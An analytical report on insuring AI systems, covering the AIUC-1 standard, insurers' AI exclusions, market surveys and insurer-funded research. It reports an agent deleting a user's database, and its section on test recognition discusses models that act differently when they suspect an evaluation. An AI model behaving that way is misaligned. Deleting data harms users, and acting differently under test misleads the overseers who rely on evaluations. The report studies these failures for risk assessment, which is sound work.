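These rules would not have saved Jason Lemkin's database, because Replit's agent deleted it by taking an action, not by writing insecure code. Other parts of AIUC-1 are more relevant, requiring companies to restrict agents to approved functions and outsiders to test for unauthorised actions every quarter. Either human approval of sensitive actions or a sandbox that separates an agent's work from live systems might have prevented the deletion, but the standard makes both optional.

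AIUC-1's two requirements on harm to society cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the core control is test results from the developer of the underlying foundation model. AIUC-1 asks for quarterly tests by outsiders for hallucinations, but not for these risks. This is partly because a firm that sells a customer service agent has neither the expertise nor the access to test a foundation model for such dangers. The arrangement also means that AIUC-1 creates paid, recurring work on common failures but little new research on catastrophic ones.

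### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. TBPN Digest reports that the policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss, and that buyers choose the three to five risks that concern them most. ElevenLabs says that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, but does not give the number of failures, the insurer, the coverage limit or the price.

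If the agents passed every test, the rule of three would put the upper bound on each category's failure rate at about 0.7%, given an average of 417 tests per category. That is up to 7,000 failures in a million conversations. ElevenLabs says companies have deployed more than three million of its voice agents, so even agents with perfect scores could lead to many claims.

That calculation also treats the tests as a random sample of ordinary conversations, but ElevenLabs describes AIUC's tests as adversarial simulations. Ordinary customers are less likely than attackers to make an agent fail, so the true failure rate may be much lower. But Mindgard points out that many scenarios are variations on one attack, so 5,835 tests provide less evidence than 5,835 unrelated ones would. In Trout and colleagues' scheme, adversarial tests are evidence about severity, so an insurer that used the pass rate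 as its probability would be putting that evidence in the wrong part of the formula.

ElevenLabs says that customers who build agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements met. Limebear says the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified an agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Shared safeguards reduce the work of certification, but a flaw in them could affect many certified agents at once.

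Other sellers rely on tests and data in similar ways. Armilla, a Canadian firm founded in 2020, covers errors, hallucinations and declines in a model's performance over time, known as model drift. In its profile *Armilla AI*, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, calls the firm its first "coverholder" to sell only AI liability insurance. A coverholder sells policies on behalf of a Lloyd's syndicate, a group of investors whose money pays the claims. According to the website agentinsured-eu, Armilla both tests the AI systems and decides whether to insure them, using capital from the insurer Chaucer. Reinsurance News reports that Testudo, a start-up that took part in Lloyd's programme for new companies, promises new data on AI liability.

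### Test scores and later claims

The formula works only if agents with better scores cause fewer or smaller losses. None of these companies has published data showing this. A simple study would compare the claims records of agents with high and low scores, allowing for how much each was used. But AIUC had only just launched its first policy in February 2026, and Kvist told TBPN Digest that he expected to lose money at first while the company gathered data. Trout and colleagues expect frequent audits in the early years to show which controls reduce losses and which tests best predict them.

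Trout and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from cyber insurance. Between 2018 and 2024, the best quarter of American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. Trout and colleagues attribute part of the gap to these insurers choosing customers better and helping them with security. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts, so this group would have paid out less than average even if luck explained all the differences. To show that testing works, they would need to compare the claims of the insurers that test most thoroughly with those of other insurers.

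The certified agents could also be unrepresentative of those a vendor deploys. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which systems to submit and which tools and data the audit will cover. A company with four agents might certify only the safest but deploy all four. If the insurance covers all four, the score will understate the risk.

An agent can also change between tests. AIUC's submission lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model, new instructions, new tools and a larger spending limit. A quarterly test in January is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it switches to a different model in February. The insurer can require notice of such changes as a condition of cover, but it then has to judge which changes require a new test, and a company that updates its agent every week will not want to wait for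 the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an up-to-date test can give the wrong result if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

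If the refund agent's claims rate is 0.1% per conversation when it suspects a test and 0.3% when it does not, the insurer will charge $37,500 instead of the correct premium of $112,500. A larger test won't help, because it will narrow the margin of error around 0.1% and make the insurer more confident in a rate that is a third of the true one.

The institute's 96% figure is about suspicion of alignment evaluations, not of customer service tests, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have anyway. The figure therefore doesn't show whether, or by how much, test scores are wrong. Test awareness is more likely to distort prices for alignment failures than prices for ordinary mistakes, because a model can avoid an unauthorised shortcut when it suspects a test but can't learn refund rules it lacks by noticing one.

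Insurers could check whether an agent fails more often in real use than in tests by comparing test results with logs of its work. If an agent exceeds its authority in one of 10,000 tests but in three of 10,000 real tasks, the insurer can triple its estimate of how often this happens. AIUC warns in its submission that a model's own account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and recommends records of what the agent did. Comparing tests with logs works for common failures that leave a trace in the logs. For a failure that happens once in ten million tasks, the insurer might wait years for a real case to compare with the test.

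AIUC-1 requires logs of agents' activity, which would make it possible to compare how agents behave during evaluations and in ordinary use. But none of its 51 requirements calls for a test of whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

### Who pays if the standard is lax

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It earns money from both certification and insurance, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. A strict standard would turn away customers for both. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but its statement of interest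 does not mention insurance.

The company also has ties to Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Kvist was an early employee there, and Goldman reports that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, is among the company's investors. There is no evidence that either connection has influenced the standard. The most obvious place to look for such influence is the requirements on catastrophic misuse, where AIUC-1 accepts the foundation model developer's own test results.

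AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. The summary of zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, says the tester has "skin in the game". This is a fair answer to the comparison with rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. It would be much stronger if AIUC paid the claims, but Kvist told TBPN Digest that traditional insurers hold the risk. Mindgard names Beazley as one of them, and says AIUC earns a commission on each policy and may receive a further payment if claims are low.

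In an invented example, AIUC sells 100 policies like the one for the refund agent, with $3.75 million in premiums and $2.4 million in expected claims. AIUC takes a 20% commission, or $750,000, plus a bonus of a fifth of the $600,000 left after claims and commission, for a total of $870,000. If a lax standard doubled the claims, the insurer would go from a $480,000 profit to a $1.8 million loss, while AIUC would lose its $120,000 bonus but keep its commission. It would also keep its certification fees, including those from companies that bought no insurance.

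In the longer run, AIUC has more to lose. It can't sell policies without an insurer's money, and an insurer that loses $1.8 million will demand stricter tests or end the arrangement. In the Lloyd's version of this arrangement, the syndicate limits what a coverholder may sell and can audit the coverholder's decisions. The pressure for a strict standard therefore comes mainly from the company that bears the losses, and it builds only as claims arrive. The insurer might find out within a year if AIUC-1 were too easy on hallucinations, but AIUC could collect commissions for decades before anyone noticed that the standard was too easy on a failure expected once in 50 years.

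One remedy is to separate testing from the sale of insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. A licence could set rules on conflicts of interest and let a regulator punish lax testing before any claims are made. But a verifier with no share in the losses would lack the financial motive that AIUC's founders cite, so the regulator would have to be able to judge the quality of the tests itself.

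## What insurers exclude, and what surveys of the market show

Few businesses that use AI have a policy designed for it. If an AI system contributes to an injury or a libel, the business will turn to its ordinary liability policies, many of which cover a broad class of harm and never mention AI. Because no clause excludes AI losses, the insurer may have to pay for them. Insurers call this silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how general liability, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses in this way for most of the time that AI has been spreading. Insurers have now begun to add clauses that exclude these losses.

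### Why insurers want to end silent cover

Silent cover exposes an insurer to losses for which it has charged no premium. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 building contractors, and their use of AI adds a 0.1% chance per year of a $200,000 claim to each policy. This raises the insurer's expected losses by $200 per policy, or $2 million in total, each year. If the chance is 1%, the total is $20 million. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. The insurer in this example therefore probably couldn't tell whether the chance was 0.1% or 1%.

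AI may also prevent accidents, and Jia and colleagues call its net effect on business risk uncertain. An insurer that excludes losses caused by AI still saves money on the accidents that AI prevents.

Accumulation risk makes insurers even more nervous. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims. The same cause can also produce claims under several types of policy. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) lists cyber, professional, employment, product and directors' liability policies among those that are unclear about AI.

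Insurers had the same problem with hacking. In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered its market to make every policy clear about whether it covered cyber losses. Insurers could comply by either covering or excluding those losses, and they have the same choice with AI. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the new AI exclusions, defended them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), arguing that an underwriter who can't exclude an uncertain exposure might refuse to insure the customer at all.

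### The standard forms and Berkley's broader wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard policy language that most American general liability insurers build on. It made three generative AI exclusions available from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to attach one to a policy.

| Form | Policy it attaches to | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
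|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some copying of other people's work in advertisements. Completed operations coverage pays for harm that a contractor's work causes after the job is finished.

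The forms treat a machine-learning model as generative AI if it learned from data and can "create content or responses". Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the full definition, which lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples. The word "responses" could extend the definition beyond chatbots and image generators. A fraud model that labels a payment "suspicious" doesn't create content in the usual sense, but an insurer could argue that the label is a response.

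These forms would have made no difference to Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada or to Jason Lemkin's deleted database. Moffatt lost money without injury or damage to property, and Lemkin lost electronic data, which the standard general liability policy does not treat as tangible property. Losses like these fall more naturally under professional or technology policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced a much broader exclusion for those.

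Berkley calls its AI exclusion "absolute" and intends it for policies covering directors' and officers' liability, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions (mistakes in professional work). According to Policyholder Pulse, a law blog for insurance buyers, it excludes claims that stem from developing, deploying or using AI, even if the AI's involvement is only alleged. It also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI law, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

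Berkley's definition covers machine-based systems that draw inferences from their inputs, including those that generate nothing, so a traditional credit-scoring model would probably qualify. The exclusion also applies to AI use "by any person or entity", which could include a supplier or a criminal using a faked voice. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a law firm's presentation to the London market, includes the same wording as an example of an absolute exclusion, but this does not show how many London insurers use it.

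CSIS objects most to the word "alleged", because it lets an insurer invoke the exclusion as soon as a claimant asserts that AI was involved. However, someone seeking compensation from a small firm usually wants the firm's insurer to pay, and so has little to gain from an allegation that removes the cover.

### Filings, approvals and actual use

In the United States, insurers generally have to file new standard forms with each state's regulator. The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions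 by April.

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force, as Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). A filing in force gives an insurer permission to use a form, but it does not show that any customer's policy contains it.

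The number of records also overstates the number of insurers. If Trades Coverage counts each form separately for each company and state, an insurance group with four companies that files three forms in 45 states would produce 540 records. Eight such groups could account for the total. CSIS gives a more useful figure of more than 60 insurers filing for AI exclusions in 2026. It also notes that AIG had no current plans to use the exclusion it had filed.

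Forecasts of how widely insurers would adopt the ISO forms varied with the forecaster's interests. In Independent Agent, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, published in The Legal Intelligencer in May 2026, noted that not all insurers had adopted them. In July, Lam told Jergler that he did not know how many had. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption. But she thought some insurers would hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive, or would charge extra for the risk instead.

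The argument continued in the autumn, when John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nobody appears to have published the share of policies that contain such an exclusion.

CSIS uses a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy to show that insurers are withdrawing coverage, but the table is poor evidence of what they have stopped covering since 2023. CSIS took it from Jia and colleagues, who had adapted it from a 2023 document by the broker Aon. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but many of them were never plausible as coverage. For example, a directors' liability policy does not pay for product recalls, whether or not AI designed the product. CSIS makes a stronger point when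 it notes that some insurers keep AI losses in a policy but pay only a small fraction of the usual limit, a restriction that does not show up in a count of exclusions.

### An engineer signs an AI draft

Suppose an engineer at a maintenance firm asks a language model to draft an inspection checklist for a hotel's boiler. The draft leaves out a test of the pressure relief valve. The engineer reads it, misses the omission and signs it. Months later the valve sticks, and the boiler bursts and injures a guest, who sues the firm for $400,000. The hotel also sues for lost bookings.

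Whether the guest's injury "arises out of" generative AI is debatable. American courts usually read the phrase broadly, requiring some causal connection between the AI and the injury but not that the AI be the main cause. On that reading, the insurer has a good case under CG 40 47 because the omission began in the AI's draft. Rosanes makes a similar point about a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

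The firm can reply that the engineer had a duty to check the list whoever wrote it, and that the cause was careless review. Underwriters at Lloyd's partly sympathize with this view. Their trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, suggests that relying on AI may resemble relying on junior staff. Professional policies routinely cover a partner who signs a trainee's flawed work. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. The firm's case would be stronger if its old, human-written checklists had also omitted the test, because the AI would then have made no difference.

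Other insurers use broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Small changes to the facts show how much the wording matters. In the table, the ISO column concerns the guest's injury claim, and the other two concern the hotel's claim under the firm's professional policy. The entries are plausible readings that a court might reject.

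| What happened | ISO: "arising out of" | "In any way involving" | Berkley: "actual or alleged use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI omitted the valve test and the engineer missed it | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The AI included the test and the engineer deleted it | Probably covered | Probably excluded | Probably covered, unless the hotel blames the AI |
| The engineer wrote the list and the AI corrected its spelling | Covered | Disputable | Covered, unless the hotel blames the AI |

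Under any of these wordings, the exclusion would apply even if two engineers had checked the draft line by line and both missed the omission, just as it would if the firm had checked nothing. An insurer that priced the risk could offer a discount to firms that check more carefully, and would want to know how many such errors a second reviewer catches.

The parties need the AI's original draft and a record of the engineer's changes to settle which row of the table applies. Without these, the insurer, which normally bears the burden of proof, may be unable to show that the exclusion applies.

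### Faults in somebody else's model

An insurer may be willing to cover one engineer's mistake but not a fault in a model that thousands of its customers use. It could write an upstream-model exclusion, which would exclude losses caused by the failure of a model that another company supplies. Cyber insurers already exclude failures of shared infrastructure such as power grids. The ISO and Berkley exclusions are much broader, since they apply to isolated mistakes as well as shared faults.

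A narrower exclusion is harder to enforce because the insurer has to show where the fault lay. Suppose the bank's refund agent starts giving more wrong answers. Those answers could look the same whether the model's provider released a faulty update, the vendor changed the agent's instructions, or the bank left an old refund policy among the documents the agent uses.

To tell them apart, the insurer needs logs that record the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents and the answer for each conversation. It can then run the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model, many times each because a model can answer the same question differently. If the old version gets 1% wrong and the new one 6%, the update accounts for about five errors in every six:

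(6% − 1%) ÷ 6% ≈ 83%

A civil court generally asks whether something more likely than not caused the harm. The insurer could therefore refuse every claim from the new version, although one error in six would have happened anyway. If the new version gets 1.8% wrong, the update accounts for 44% of its errors, and the insurer might have to pay every claim. On this evidence alone, the insurer can rely on the exclusion only if the error rate has more than doubled. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, nobody can compare the two.

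The bank holds many of the logs and would lose its cover by producing the ones that implicate the model. The insurer would have to require complete logs as a condition of cover and secure the right to inspect them. Insurers are far from doing this. The Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business and collect little data about it when they sell a policy.

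If the exclusion were enforceable, the bank would have few ways to recover its loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A bank that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million through a faulty update could recover at most $60,000 from the provider.

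### What businesses say they would buy

The best-known evidence of demand for AI cover is the survey behind Jia and colleagues' report, which the Geneva Association commissioned and published in October 2025. The online survey, conducted in February 2025, covered 100 respondents in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents had to use generative AI at work, have bought or renewed business insurance within the previous three years, and have some control over their organisation's insurance decisions.

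More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The first figure appears to come from the question "What Gen-AI-related risks do you want covered by your insurance?", which offered a list of risks, along with "Not sure" and "None of the above". Respondents could select a risk without agreeing to pay for cover, so their answers show that they considered these risks relevant but give little idea of how many would pay for a policy.

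The second question was "How much extra would you be willing to pay for Gen-AI-related coverage?" Respondents could choose less than 10% of their organisation's current insurance costs, 10–20%, or more than 20%. They could also answer that their existing insurance should include the risks at no extra charge, or that they were not sure. The published question doesn't specify a limit, deductible or exclusions, all of which affect what a policy is worth.

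Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on insurance and runs an agent like the refund agent. The earlier formula gave a premium of $37,500 for that agent, which is about 19% of the company's current insurance spending. A respondent who ticked 10–20% might pay that much, or might have meant only 11%. Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. A larger sample would not fix this. An insurer would learn more by offering a real policy to customers at randomly assigned prices and counting the sales.

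More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms also believed that their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Some of the stated demand may therefore come from firms that want to keep cover they thought they had. The survey preceded the ISO forms, so it cannot show whether exclusions have made businesses more eager to buy separate cover.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the headline figures if every group exaggerates to a similar degree. More than 70% of medium-sized and large firms said they would pay at least 10% more, compared with fewer than 40% of the smallest. Jia and colleagues also found that severe failures were associated with higher demand, but frequent minor failures were not necessarily. They conclude that businesses mainly want protection against large losses. However, the products that insurers can price most easily, such as Munich Re's performance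 cover, suit frequent small losses.

### What underwriters think

The Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 survey responses in the second and third quarters of 2025, 94% of them from underwriters, and announced the results in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). Respondents chose which of 65 AI loss scenarios to answer, and only four scenarios received enough answers to report.

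For each scenario, the association rated from 1 to 5 how plausible the loss was and how large it could be relative to a typical policy limit, then multiplied the two. "AI produces erroneous advice/service to clients, causing a loss" scored highest, at 10.72 out of 25, which is less than half the maximum. Downtime from an AI malfunction scored 9.82, an injury to a passenger in a self-driving car 8.19, and a recall of products that AI had designed or made 4.57.

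The survey results also come from very few people. The published percentages are consistent with about 19 answers on professional advice, 11 on self-driving cars, eight on downtime and six on recalls. The finding that 58% expected bad advice to cause losses up to the full policy limit would then represent 11 underwriters. The association's text also gives a second score for the bad-advice scenario, 10.37. With so few answers, the scenario's lead over downtime means little.

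Only 18% of all responses rated clients' management of AI risks as inadequate. This confidence is hard to trust, because respondents told the association that they were far removed from their clients' use of AI and had little claims data.

This modest concern seems inconsistent with the rush to file exclusions in the United States. Part of the explanation may be that the association asked about the size of a single loss, while many insurers fear thousands of losses from one cause. It also told respondents to assume that the policy covered the loss. The association asked about exclusions too but withheld the answers, saying they would depend too much on the exact facts and clause.

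### Berliner's criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Errors may be systematic |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | One fault could disrupt many businesses |
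| Average loss | A moderate, predictable cost | Costs vary widely and data are scarce |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Records are few and uses differ |
| Information asymmetry | An insurer that can see the risk | Insurers struggle to check clients' systems and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price |
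| Coverage limits | Limits that meet customers' needs | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some outputs are harmful or biased |
| Legality | Cover that the law permits | Copyright and liability law are unsettled |

According to CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria, raised concerns on five and passed one. Two of the failures were maximum possible loss and information asymmetry. CSIS lists the third as average loss in its main discussion but as loss frequency in its summary. Average loss seems more likely, since Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

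CSIS compares Air Canada's C$812 with a $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to show how unpredictable the average loss is. It attributes all three to systems that confidently generate false content, but the Arup fraud involved criminals using a deepfake, and Anthropic's settlement concerned its use of copyrighted books. An insurer would price chatbot errors, fraud and copyright claims separately, so the range is little help in estimating the average loss on any one policy.

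Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. A single rating for all of generative AI also hides large differences. For example, an airline's fare chatbot makes small, frequent mistakes that a tester can count. Better tests and logs could fix most of the actuarial weaknesses for a system like that, but they would do less about the maximum possible loss across a whole portfolio.

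### What exclusions do to research

In the example of the 10,000 contractors, silent cover costs the insurer $2 million a year. A study that showed contractors how to cut these losses by a tenth would be worth $200,000 a year to the insurer. Once the insurer excludes AI losses, it gains nothing from the study. The contractors still benefit, but only by an average of $20 each a year, so none of them has much reason to pay for it.

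An exclusion for AI losses removes a reason for research, but many insurers were not acting on that reason. Lockton Re's remark and the Lloyd's survey both describe companies that were exposed to AI losses and had barely begun to collect data on them.

The contractor also learns from the exclusion that the gap exists. A business that believed it was covered may now look for a policy that names AI, and the seller of that policy needs some basis for its price. Independent Agent reports that Testudo created its product partly in response to the coming exclusions. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* credits the exclusions with the arrival of new AI-specific cover, which is only partly right because Munich Re had been selling aiSure for years before the ISO forms appeared.

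Testudo also shows that new insurance cover doesn't necessarily lead to new tests of AI systems. It promised customers a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits" and offered to monitor AI litigation for them instead. Insurers can use lawsuits to estimate how often claims arise and what they cost, but they learn little from them about why a system failed.

Insurers may also restore cover only for the losses that are easiest to measure. An insurer could exclude all AI losses, then sell cover for a chatbot's wrong answers at a price based on test results. Losses from a flaw that affected thousands of businesses at once would stay excluded, so the insurer would have no claims of its own to justify studying the flaw. Yet businesses in the Geneva Association's survey seemed most anxious to insure large losses.

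Exclusions could even make failures harder to study. After the boiler accident, the maintenance firm and the injured guest would both want the insurer to pay, so both would have a reason not to mention the AI draft. If neither mentions it, the insurer will record the accident as an engineer's mistake.

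## What insurers pay researchers to study

Many insurers have excluded AI losses without studying them, but a few pay for research on how AI systems fail or lend staff to it. Insurers, reinsurers and insurance brokers have supported at least eleven projects and papers since 2023. Only one, a British partnership called AI2, has a published budget.

### Research for insurers' own use

An insurer may fund AI research to learn how AI fails, or to get AI that helps it sell policies and handle claims. Generali, an Italian insurer, began working with three research teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2025. A newsletter article, *Insurers Partnering with Academia to Advance AI Innovation*, lists the subjects as risk modelling, assessing property and casualty claims, and "smart underwriting". Generali will presumably check how often the resulting models are wrong, but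 the work is meant to improve its own business.

AXA announced in a December 2024 newsletter that it had joined the corporate affiliate programme of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which brings companies together with faculty through lectures and research (AXA, 2024). The newsletter lists AXA's interests as including sustainability metrics, better prediction, reasoning in language models, fairness, and interpretability (working out why a model gave a particular answer). Some of these topics bear on reliability, but the affiliation is weak evidence of what AXA wants researchers to find out, because it is not a grant for a particular study.

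### AI2

The University of Edinburgh leads Assurance and Insurance for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a £2 million partnership with Warwick, Oxford and AXA that it announced in July 2025 (University of Edinburgh, 2025). Part of the money comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, through the Prosperity Partnerships scheme.

None of the partners' announcements gives AXA's share. *UK businesses and academia partner up in cutting-edge research*, from the council's parent body, UKRI, puts the totals for all 23 partnerships in the round at £41 million of public money and £56 million from businesses and academia. If AI2 followed the average, the public would pay about £0.85 million, leaving £1.15 million for AXA and the universities together. The real split could be quite different. AI2 is also smaller than the average partnership in the round, which has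 £4.2 million.

The University of Warwick's *New partnership to develop insurance for AI risks* (2025) gives the fullest account of the research. The partners want to build a framework for auditing AI systems on measures such as accuracy, bias and privacy. Warwick's researchers will develop guarantees of security, privacy, fairness and resilience for AI used in transport, manufacturing and energy infrastructure, and study how these guarantees should affect premiums.

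The last question is especially hard for bias. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 8% in another, with 10,000 such applicants in each. Closing the gap would spare 400 people a wrong rejection. If one in 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants sues, and each case costs $50,000, closing the gap would also save the insurer $20,000 on average, which the insurer could pass on to the lender as a discount. If applicants never learn why the lender refused them, hardly any will sue and the discount disappears, although the harm to them is the same.

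Lukasz Szpruch, the mathematician who leads AI2, wrote *The New Frontier* with Tobi Schneider, who spent 12 years in the insurance industry and helps to arrange Edinburgh's research on AI and insurance. They recommend that insurers start with what counts as failure for the business, turn that into a metric, and monitor it for as long as the system is in use. They also suggest guarantees much like the ones Munich Re sells, premiums that rise with use, and lower prices for safer systems.

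They also warn that small errors can build up over the course of a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An audit that reported only the accuracy per step would make the agent look much more reliable to an insurer than it is.

In Edinburgh Futures Institute's *New partnership aims to develop insurance for AI risks*, Szpruch says AI insurance should cover "unintended behaviour" even when a system is working within its design. That could include modest alignment failures, such as a coding agent deleting a database. The announcements don't mention deception by AI systems or loss of control over them, although a failure in the energy infrastructure that Warwick will study could be very costly.

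Trout and colleagues cite *Insuring AI*, a paper by Szpruch and others that has the same title as Prosiegel's slides. The paper appeared in September 2025, only two months after the partners announced AI2, so many of its ideas probably predate the project.

### Munich Re's papers

Munich Re has published more on AI failures than any other insurer in this group. In the company's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, Michael von Gablenz, who leads its AI insurance team, describes research with Oxford and Stanford on failure rates, copyright and correlated errors. In *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Urosevic reports that von Gablenz's predecessor, Michael Berger, also mentioned Berkeley and said the work had appeared in academic journals. Five papers by Munich Re staff cover these three subjects, but none has a Berkeley co-author.

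Two of the five papers, by Singh and colleagues and by Ghandwani and colleagues, estimate failure rates. Singh and colleagues' method uses two sets of cases. The first needs known answers, but the second, which represents the cases the model will handle in use, needs only the inputs. An insurer could therefore use a client's latest cases as the second set without waiting months to learn the right answers.

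Two more papers are about how to stop image generators from copying their training data. In *Safer Prompts*, a collaboration between Munich Re and Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to make an image from each of 5,000 training image captions. For 67 captions, the generated image scored above 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure of similarity to a training image. They then generated 75 images from each of these captions with each of four prompts.

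| Prompt | Images above the similarity threshold |
|---|---|
| Caption only | 41.4% |
| Caption with a list of things to avoid | 34.8% |
| Caption with detailed instructions to be original | 20.4% |
| Caption with step-by-step instructions, including a final check | 9.6% |

The step-by-step prompt worked best, but its images scored lower on an automatic measure of attractiveness. The 41.4% figure also comes from captions chosen because they had produced a close match. Across all captions, the rate was 67 in 5,000, or 1.3%. If the best prompt reduced that rate in the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.3%. A business that publishes 20,000 images a year would then have about 60 close matches instead of 270. Ordinary customers would probably have fewer, because they don't usually type in captions from the training data.

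In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, who all work for Munich Re, tested combinations of these techniques on several models. An insurer could use results like these at almost no cost by making it a condition of cover that policyholders add a tested instruction to every prompt.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), the fifth paper, deals with accumulation risk. Lin works for Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer that Munich Re owns. The three researchers trained different types of model on the same data and checked whether the models made the same mistakes. When the models predicted Californian house prices, every pair had positively correlated errors, and similar types of model often had correlations above 0.7.

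To see what such a figure means, suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.7, the share rises to:

0.1² + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.3%

Much smaller correlations can matter to an insurer with many policies. If the losses of any two policyholders have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss on n similar policies is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the losses were independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, independent failures gave a standard deviation of about $0.3 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about $1 million, and a correlation of 0.1 to about $3.2 million.

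Li and colleagues' experiments can't supply this ρ. They gave the models the same test cases, but the insurer needs the correlation between two policyholders' losses over a year, and those policyholders have different customers. The researchers also adapted a range of foundation models to several tasks and found that those with low error rates on one task tended to have low error rates on similar tasks. This is useful when choosing a foundation model, but it doesn't show that two products built on the same one will fail at the same time. Li and colleagues describe their paper as a starting point, and it is the only one of the eleven projects that measures how failures are correlated.

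### Reports on law and the insurance market

Three other projects study insurance for AI more than AI systems themselves. In the first, the Aioi R&D Lab - Oxford, which is linked to the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, worked with the AI company Mind Foundry, an Oxford initiative on AI governance, and the Institute for Law & AI in the United States. They asked how insurers might address AI's harms and how governments could use insurance to regulate AI, according to Mind Foundry's *Insuring Against AI Risk*.

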